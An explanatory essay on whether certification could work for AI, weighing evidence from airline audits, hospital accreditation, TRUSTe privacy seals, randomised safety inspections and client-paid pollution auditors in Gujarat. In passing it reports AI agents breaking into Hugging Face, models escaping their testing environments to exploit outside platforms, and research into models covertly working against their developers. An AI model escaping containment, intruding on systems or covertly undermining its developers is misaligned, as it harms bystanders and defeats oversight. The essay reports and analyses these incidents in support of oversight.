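# Can AI certification work? What certification in other industries shows, for today's systems and for human-level AI

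## What is certification, and what problem does it solve?

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets a set of written criteria. It usually follows an examination, most often by an outsider. Examples include the Energy Star label on a refrigerator and the ISO 9001 certificate for quality management that firms in global supply chains show to their customers. A university degree works in much the same way. Governments, companies and researchers now propose to certify artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them. Aviation, medical devices, finance and other industries have run certification schemes for decades, and their record is the best evidence available on whether certification could work for AI.

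### The information problem

Makers know more about their products than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), an economics paper about second-hand cars, showed that this imbalance can shut down a market entirely.

In his example, with dollar amounts added, the cars on a market range evenly in quality, and their value to their current owners runs from nothing to $2,000. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every sale should leave both sides better off. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars must sell at one price.

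At a price of $2,000, every owner will sell. But the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and therefore $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $2,000. If the price drops to $1,500, owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of $750 to their owners, so a buyer will pay only $1,125. If the price drops to $1,125, the next-best cars leave the market too. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so the price is always too high and no car is sold. The missed sales lose an average of $500 in value per car, and most of that loss falls on the owners of good cars, who have deceived nobody.

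Now suppose a trustworthy inspector puts a sticker on every car that is worth at least $1,500 to its owner. These cars are worth an average of $1,750 to their owners and $2,625 to buyers, so they can all sell at any price between $2,000 and $2,625. The sticker doesn't show a car's exact quality, but it still allows the best cars to sell. It has to be accurate, though. If the inspector gives a sticker to everyone who asks, buyers can again judge a car only by the average of all the cars, and owners of good cars withdraw them from the market again.

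Real markets rarely vanish this completely, partly because certificates are only one remedy. Akerlof also lists guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers punish the seller. Both look weaker for the AI risks people worry about most. A guarantee is worth little if the damage exceeds what the maker can pay, and customers can punish a seller only after the product has failed them.

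The argument also has a gap when applied to AI, because it is about buyers, and many of the people an AI system might harm have bought nothing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander. Bystanders can't press for a certificate by refusing to buy, so the pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as the law or an insurer.

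How hard the information problem is to solve depends on what is hidden. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a paper that applies management research on certification to AI, distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect credence attributes only over many observations. For example, one rejected applicant cannot tell whether a loan-scoring system is biased, but someone with ten thousand of its decisions might. Outsiders cannot detect Potemkin attributes, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, no matter how many observations they make. These include how thoroughly a company tested a model before release and how it secured the model. An assessor can therefore judge a credence attribute with enough data, but needs access to the inside of the company to judge a Potemkin attribute.

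### From standard to accreditation

The example of a toaster shows how the parts of a certification scheme fit together. First, a committee writes a standard that sets the criteria for a safe toaster, such as how hot the casing may become. The manufacturer (the applicant) submits its new model, and a laboratory (the assessor) tests samples against the standard. A certifier, such as Underwriters Laboratories, then decides whether the results show that the toaster meets the standard and, if so, issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then print the certifier's mark on the product. The same firm can be both assessor and certifier.

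An accreditation body checks the laboratories and certifiers themselves. In the United States, ANAB accredits laboratories and product certifiers, each against a separate international standard, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*. The audience is the people the certificate informs, who here are the shopper, the shop and perhaps a fire insurer. The shopper reads none of the paperwork. She trusts the mark because she trusts the certifier, and her reason for trusting the certifier, if she has one, is that an accreditation body has checked its work.

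The official terms for certification come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly. It defines accreditation as a formal demonstration of a body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation. It also covers what happens after a certifier issues a certificate. Surveillance is the repeated checking that keeps the certificate valid, suspension is a temporary restriction, and withdrawal is the certifier taking the certificate back. A certificate does not by itself give the buyer any legal guarantee.

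For AI, several links in this chain are missing. Companies either produce the evidence for their safety claims themselves or choose the outsiders who do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises this practice and calls for an accreditation body. Terms are also used inconsistently. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to "certifying" independent verification organisations, private bodies that would review AI systems for safety risks. The standard term for recognising an assessor is accreditation, which does not yet give the public any information about any AI system.

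### Audits, licences and evaluations

Three other activities are often called certification. In an audit, someone gathers evidence about an organisation or product and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. The result may be a certificate or a private report to the board.

A licence is legal permission to do something. Practising medicine without one is illegal, whereas selling an uncertified product is often legal but harder. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel advised California to license AI auditors and to revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or technical expertise. A certificate also works as a licence when the law requires it for entering a market.

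Model evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do, and it doesn't require a pass mark. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside groups access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, is to study whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. The work is to lead to public reports, which may well be more informative than a certificate, but it doesn't include certification. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells both evaluation and certification, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Its performance test for chatbots and similar applications gives customers an account of results and weaknesses, while customers who pass its assessment of how they manage a product's risks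 receive a certificate and a mark.

Schemes can also be voluntary or mandatory, and in either kind the assessor can be the maker or an outsider. The EU's CE mark is mandatory for many goods, but for low-risk ones the maker itself declares that the product complies. No general law requires ISO 9001 certification, but outside auditors do the assessing. According to Cihon and colleagues, mandatory schemes achieve higher compliance, while research sometimes finds voluntary ones more cost-effective.

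A maker's own declaration is commonly called self-certification, although ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for statements by third parties. A third party is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product. A purchaser who inspects a supplier is a second party. The maker is the first party, and so is a consultant it hires and controls, even if the consultant works for a separate company. Self-certification is cheap and quick, but the maker has an obvious conflict of interest. Audits and legal liability can reduce that conflict, but liability applies after the harm, so it is a poor safeguard where the first accident could be a catastrophe.

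### What can be certified, and how it goes wrong

Cihon and colleagues sort certification by whether it applies to a product, a process, a person or an organisation. In AI, the product would be a model or an application built on it, the process would be the way a company trains and tests its models, the person would be an engineer, and the organisation would be the company as a whole.

It matters whether a certificate covers a model, a company or an engineer. A model's certificate may not apply after retraining, because the retrained version is arguably a different product. A company's certificate remains valid after the next release, but it gives a user less information about the system she is using. An engineer's certificate shows what she knew on the day of the exam, in a field whose methods change quickly.

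Whatever it certifies, a scheme can fail in two ways. The first is a symbol-substance gap, in which something holds a certificate without meeting the criteria, or meets the criteria but is refused a certificate. A car inspector who gives every car a sticker creates this gap. For AI, *AI Certification* gives the example of "ethics washing", in which a company proclaims ethical principles but does not enforce them in its products.

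The means-ends gap occurs when developers meet a scheme's criteria but the scheme still does not achieve its purpose. Suppose a scheme requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. If a better dataset comes out, developers who keep using the old one to comply will have systems that are less fair than they could be. Criteria can also shift a problem elsewhere, as when a performance requirement increases computing power and therefore energy use. Or they can be so rigid that they forbid a better solution.

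Stricter assessors narrow the symbol-substance gap but not the means-ends gap, which they may widen by enforcing the wrong criteria more thoroughly. It is not always clear which gap is present. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test and badly in use. Its certificate is false if the standard required the model to be safe, but true and useless if the standard required only that the model pass the test. A certification body can therefore avoid issuing false certificates by writing narrower criteria, so outsiders should read the wording of a standard before they give weight to its pass rate.

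### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Most of the current argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The systems that qualify change from year to year, so criteria written for one may not fit its successor. Human-level AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in most kinds of intellectual work, raises a harder problem. Cihon and colleagues doubted that such a system could usefully be certified once it exists.

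Policymakers are committing to outside checks faster than anyone is building the means to carry them out. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, California published recommendations for state-set baseline standards and mandatory independent verification (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Six companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for having minimum internal standards in place (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

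In other industries, certification mostly came after standards and methods of assessment, which it depends on. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It reported in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, was still awaiting approval in 2023, and BSI now certifies companies against it. These certificates cover how a company manages AI, so they don't show whether anyone can yet certify that a frontier model is safe.

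### What success would require

For a certificate to do for AI what the honest sticker did for the cars, meeting the standard must reduce the harm that the scheme exists to prevent. The assessors must be competent enough to find a failure and honest enough to report it, which is difficult when they depend on the company for access or income. They need their own evidence as well as the applicant's documents, and the tests must predict how the system behaves in use. Checking must continue after certification, because both the system and the ways of attacking it will change. Makers also need a reason to take part, so certification must bring them something they want or be required by law, and failing must have consequences for them.

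Certification must meet all of these conditions to work. If the assessor passes every applicant, the test measures the wrong thing, or the riskiest developers never apply, meeting the other conditions does not help.

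## Are certified products and organisations actually better?

Certified firms often have better records than uncertified ones. That alone doesn't show that certification helps, because firms usually choose whether to apply, and those that do may have been better or worse to begin with. Researchers call this selection, and they have to account for it in every study of a voluntary scheme.

### How selection misleads

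In a hypothetical group of 100 factories, half are careful and have 2 accidents a year each, and half are careless and have 6. A certificate that changes nothing becomes available. It appeals mostly to careful factories, which have little to fix, so 40 of them get it and only 10 careless ones do. The certified factories average 2.8 accidents a year and the uncertified ones 5.2, so the certificate seems to cut accidents by almost half even though it has no effect.

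Next, suppose the certificate does prevent a quarter of the accidents at any factory that gets it. This time careless factories want it most, perhaps because customers are pressing them, so 40 careless factories and 10 careful ones get it. The certified factories average 3.9 accidents and the uncertified ones 2.8, so the certificate seems to increase accidents even though it reduces them.

Following the same firms over time doesn't always solve the problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, runs Voluntary Protection Programs, which workplaces can join and stay in only if their injury rate is below their industry's average. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US Congress, imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programs'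 methods, which in his example have no effect. Two years later, some firms have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members' records then show an improvement that the programs did not cause. A fair comparison would have to include the firms that tried and didn't qualify.

Researchers therefore often compare changes at certified firms with changes over the same period at uncertified firms that looked similar beforehand. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, applied this method to forests in Mexico, using data on permits, geography and social and economic conditions. The method accounts for differences that researchers can measure and those that stay constant, but it can't separate the effect of certification from that of an unrecorded change, such as the arrival of a new manager who applies for a certificate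 and also replaces the dangerous machinery.

### Airlines

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, has a safety audit called IOSA and a registry of audited airlines. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. In a fact sheet, IATA presents such gaps as "positive results" of the audit.

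But the two groups fly different aircraft. Airlines outside the registry rely much more on turboprops, which are propeller planes and usually smaller than jets. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025 and jets had 1.03, according to IATA (2026). IATA's figures imply roughly 3.7 million turboprop flights worldwide and 8.2 million flights by unregistered airlines. If unregistered airlines had made all of the turboprop flights and the audit had no effect, they would still have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights, close to the actual 2.55.

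That is an extreme case, since registered airlines fly turboprops too. Every IATA member that can undergo the audit is on the registry. Between 2021 and 2025, members had 1.16 turboprop accidents per million flights, compared with 3.70 for all airlines. The gap was much smaller for jets, at 0.78 compared with 0.98. Aircraft type therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference in accident rates, but geography may explain some of the rest. In 2025, African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.16, and those regions also differ in their runways and regulators.

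Deaths are even harder to compare because fatal accidents are rare (seven in 2024 and eight in 2025). IATA puts the fatality risk of unregistered airlines at 0.00 per million flights in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025. Judged by the deaths of 2024 alone, the audit would appear to have made flying more dangerous.

### Factories and management standards

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the scheme's monitoring and penalties are weak. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, also by Potoski and Prakash, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government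 regulations.

Studies disagree about whether ISO 14001 improves firms' environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt the standard might be an effective strategy for governments. But in another version of the paper, Nemati and colleagues list at least four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance, and suggest a reason why results differ. Heavy polluters may seek the certificate to calm the public and attract fewer government inspections, in which case it might do little to reduce their pollution. A study that averages over clean and dirty factories could miss this.

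The dispute matters for AI because Cihon and colleagues cite research on ISO 14001 as evidence that well-built certification schemes can change what companies do. In that research, certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and companies with such practices performed better. These correlations don't show that certification caused either difference. The evidence is encouraging but too mixed to support a confident prediction about a new industry.

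*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar ones that didn't, nearly 1,000 in total. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and payroll also grew faster, according to the paper's 2008 version.

Some of this could be selection that the matching missed. A company that expects to close next year is unlikely to spend money on a certificate, and a company that has just won a large customer may need one. Also, survival and growth are good for the company and its workers, but a buyer can't tell from them whether the products got better.

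### Hospitals

In health care, "accreditation" usually means what other industries call certification. An outside body assesses a hospital against a standard and approves it. US hospitals that want payment from Medicare, a public insurance scheme mainly for older people, need either accreditation by an approved private body or a review by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with those reviewed by a state agency. It used 4.2 million Medicare admissions at 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them accredited, and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and each hospital's size, type and location.

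| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, 6 surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The researchers concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with death rates. The gap for medical conditions missed the strict threshold they had set because they were testing several outcomes. But the study can't rule out a benefit of four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which would be well worth having. On the other hand, the accredited hospitals were larger and more often had intensive care units, so selection should have made their results look better.

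The hospitals in the comparison group also get outside inspections, so the study can't show what would happen without any. State agencies inspect these hospitals every year without warning, while private bodies need to visit theirs only once every three years.

In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He counted 170 published analyses, of which 135 favoured accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits, 5 reported no benefit and none reported overall harm. Both counts give weak studies the same weight as strong ones, so they are less impressive than they look. Several of the favourable studies in the review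 compared hospitals with high and low compliance, but a well-run hospital may both comply better and have fewer patient deaths.

Lam and colleagues also cite a study which found that death rates fell among patients admitted in the week of an unannounced inspection, then returned to their previous level. Selection is a less likely explanation here, since the hospitals did not choose the week. The inspectors apparently changed how staff worked, but only while they were there.

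### When certified websites were worse

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals meant to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on Microsoft and eBay pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave a new email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Visitors and certifiers mostly lacked this information. He then compared about half a million of the most popular sites.

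By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 sites without one. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and giving it a single email address led to 485 messages a week. Another belonged to a company whose advertising software disguised itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

A seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In his data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

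The mechanism is adverse selection, the same problem that drives good cars out of the market in Akerlof's model. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, so a bad site could get a seal about as easily as a good one, and bad sites had a lot to gain from looking safe. TRUSTe also had little reason to be stricter, because it charged members up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from sites it rejected. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

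Edelman suggests that sites kept paying for the seal because some visitors learn slowly, or never learn, that such a seal is worthless. TRUSTe's first members were reputable, and later applicants could profit from the reputation those members had given the seal. If this explanation is right, the membership should have got worse over time, and it did. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to judge earlier members by their later behaviour, so he assumed that a site's trustworthiness did not change.

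This study calls for some caution. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Complicated sites can fail automated tests in more ways than simple ones, although the gap remained when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and that some of the sites he named were no longer in its programme.

TRUSTe's objection to the measure had some merit, because its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. A site could meet the criteria and still fill a visitor's inbox, which is a means-ends gap. But visitors probably saw the seal as a general sign of good behaviour, and a certifier can't easily reject that interpretation when its customers rely on it.

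BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data (1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. Its checks were slow, and it built up a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants.

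### What happens when chance decides

Selection disappears if firms have no say in who gets checked. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) used this as a natural experiment. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 eligible firms that Cal/OSHA had not picked, each matched to an inspected firm in the same industry and region with a similar number of employees.

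Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the controls (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be chance.

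Levine and his colleagues measured injuries using workers' compensation claims because inspections don't change the incentives to record claims. Firms also keep their own injury logs, but inspectors often find these incomplete and demand better ones, so an inspection can raise the number of logged injuries even if it makes the workplace safer. After OSHA fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

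The Cal/OSHA study is the best evidence that outside checking can reduce harm. But Cal/OSHA was enforcing the law and issued no certificates, and the study covered only single-site firms with at least 10 employees. It also did not measure improvements that firms made because they feared an inspection. Another randomised experiment, in the Indian state of Gujarat, changed pollution auditors' incentives at factories that already had to be audited.

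### What separates the schemes that worked

The clearest difference is whether the assessor gathers its own evidence. Cal/OSHA's inspectors went to the workplace, while TRUSTe mostly took applicants at their word. BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe and had better members, which fits the pattern.

Certification also seems to work better when its criteria are closely tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. A safety inspector, for example, looks for hazards that injure people. Lam and colleagues suggest that hospital accreditation has little measurable effect because accreditors focus more on structures and procedures than on how patients fare. Studies that measure procedures tend to find more benefit from accreditation. According to Lam and colleagues, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found marginally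 better scores at accredited hospitals, though most of its authors worked for The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor.

It is less clear whether penalties are necessary. Levine cites evaluations of two voluntary programmes, one for chemical companies and one for ski resorts, that found no evidence of better environmental performance. ISO 14001 also has weak penalties, yet Potoski and Prakash found that certification was associated with lower emissions, possibly because all the facilities in their emissions study were already regulated under the Clean Air Act. If so, a similar scheme for AI might achieve much less in places without a comparable law.

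This comparison covers only a handful of schemes that also differ in many other ways, so it suggests only that these features are likely to help. The case for independent evidence is the strongest, because TRUSTe and BBBOnLine certified the same kind of product at the same time.

### What an AI scheme should record from the start

More than 25 years after forest certification began, Blackman and colleagues wrote that little was still known about whether it affects deforestation. An AI scheme could avoid this problem by collecting the right data before issuing its first certificate.

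Evaluating an AI certification scheme would require a record of every applicant, including those that failed or withdrew, and of each applicant's incidents in the years before it applied. Otherwise lucky firms of the kind Levine describes would make the scheme look effective. It would also require the same data on uncertified developers, which probably means a legal duty to report. Someone other than the certifier should collect the reports, and certified and uncertified companies should have to report the same things. If certified companies simply keep better records, they will appear to have more incidents.

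Incident counts mean little without a measure of use. Airlines report accidents per million flights, and an AI scheme could report incidents per million tasks, with separate rates for systems with different abilities and levels of access. An AI agent that can run code on a company's servers can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions, so comparing their rates directly would repeat the mistake of comparing turboprops with jets. The scheme should also count near misses, because catastrophes may be too rare to show whether it works.

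For AI products with thousands of business users, such as software that screens job applicants, a regulator could copy California and choose at random which users to inspect first. Those still waiting would be the control group. Frontier AI is much harder to study this way because so few companies build it. Only six signed the White House accord, while the California study needed 818 firms to detect a 9% fall in injuries, and even then the true effect could have been as small as 2%. A regulator could still randomise within each company, for example by drawing lots to decide which internal projects get a surprise inspection, and then compare how often inspected and uninspected projects break the company's own safety rules. Staff might apply what they learned on one project to another, which would hide part of the effect.

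## What happens when a firm chooses and pays its own assessor?

Most outside assessors work for the firms they assess. Under this client-pays model, the firm picks its assessor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. TRUSTe sold its privacy seals this way. Evidence from several industries shows that client-paid assessors often pass clients that should fail. It also shows that changing who chooses, pays and checks the assessors can greatly reduce the problem.

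### When leniency pays

An assessor who finds that a product fails can report the failure and risk losing the client, or pass the product and risk detection. Leniency pays when

*B* > *p* × *L*

Here *B* is the profit from business the assessor keeps by being lenient, *p* is the chance that someone detects the false pass, and *L* is what the assessor loses if that happens.

Suppose a laboratory has ten clients, each worth $100,000 in future profit. One client's product fails, and the client will leave if the laboratory reports it. If the laboratory passes the product anyway and is caught, it will lose its licence and with it the whole $1 million. The false pass is more profitable if the chance of being caught is below 10%. At 2%, the expected loss is $20,000, which is less than the $100,000 lost by reporting the failure. At 20%, the expected loss is $200,000, so reporting the failure is more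 profitable.

Suppose instead that the same $1 million comes from three equal clients. Each is worth about $333,000, so the chance of detection must exceed about 33% to keep the laboratory honest. In this example, the break-even chance equals the client's share of the laboratory's business, so an assessor with few clients needs much closer supervision.

Real cases are more complicated. A reputation for leniency can attract new clients, and skipping the measurements saves money, so both add to *B*. Fines add to *L*. An assessor may also favour a client unconsciously.

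### Can reputation keep assessors honest?

Reputation could partly replace supervision. If buyers learn that a certifier sells passes, its certificates become worthless and its clients leave. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) worked out when this threat is enough to make a certifier refuse bribes. He found that honest certification requires high prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge if bribery were impossible, because a certifier that earns little from honest work has little to lose if it is caught taking bribes. Honesty is also easier for a large certifier, which risks more business with each false pass, so the market tends towards a single firm.

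A certifier with no competitors may also withhold much of what it learns. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models certifiers that choose how much to reveal. In the model, a monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

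According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), Lizzeri's result still holds when bribery is possible, because nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificates reveal almost nothing. But such certificates give makers no reason to improve their products. So in theory, competition among certifiers can make certificates more informative, but concentration makes it easier for them to stay honest, and which effect is stronger depends on the market.

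### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on the client-pays model comes from Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator.

The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, and the regulator trusted their reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

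Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative in a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

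Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked plants under the usual system, without warning their auditors. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors' reports put the share 29 percentage points higher. Many of these false passes were just under the limit, perhaps because such readings attract little attention. The readings for airborne particles show this most clearly:

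| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so better auditors were not the reason. If these firms were biased, their bias responded to incentives. That counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and others, that auditors with close ties to their clients can't be impartial.

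Plants in the reformed system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

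The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants under the usual system raised the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They argue that these readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator punished large violations far more often than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where a plant was less than 50% over. Truthful audits therefore reduced pollution where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

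The researchers had too few plants to test the four parts of the reform separately, so they tested them as a package and can't tell how much each part contributed. There are two hints, though. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants still under the usual system, apparently because they now expected re-checks there too.

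The parts also depend on one another. Assignment removes most of *B*, since an auditor can't keep a client by pleasing it. Re-checks raise *p*, and a better fee raises *L*. But with a better fee and no re-checks, auditors could pocket the extra money or share it with the plant. With re-checks but no assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. If auditors were assigned but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

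Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, reports that the revised scheme cited the study's findings. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditors and plants pay a fixed fee. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

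### Competition for customers who want a pass

Competition usually improves quality, but a driver whose car pollutes too much may prefer a test station that will pass it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State. They compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and area.

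The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't attract drivers with a discount. Each additional rival was associated with a station passing about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect is small, but some stations had many rivals. New stations were especially lenient when they faced competition.

The test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, while servicing and repairing a typical car could bring a garage over $1,000 a year in gross profit. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. In the inequality, *B* was many times the fee.

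The researchers couldn't assign rivals at random, so busy neighbourhoods might differ in ways they missed. But stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when there were more other stations nearby. These stations have no customers to lose, so competition for customers is the most likely explanation for the leniency elsewhere.

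In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This supervision did not remove the link between competition and leniency. That finding is relevant to the current dispute over whether AI developers should choose among competing verifiers.

### Credit ratings and Enron

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the large ones mostly charge those borrowers. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that after a third agency entered the market, ratings rose and gave investors less accurate information. This is contrary to the hopeful case in Lizzeri's theory, in which competition improves accuracy.

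Two other studies, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, connect the bias to business interests. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap predicted later downgrades, so the agency apparently had the expertise to rate more accurately. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by borrowers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

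The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows that even the risk of a ruinous penalty may not be enough to keep an assessor strict with a client that pays it. It audited Enron, an American energy company, and also sold it consulting services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors, and Andersen's auditing business collapsed the following year.

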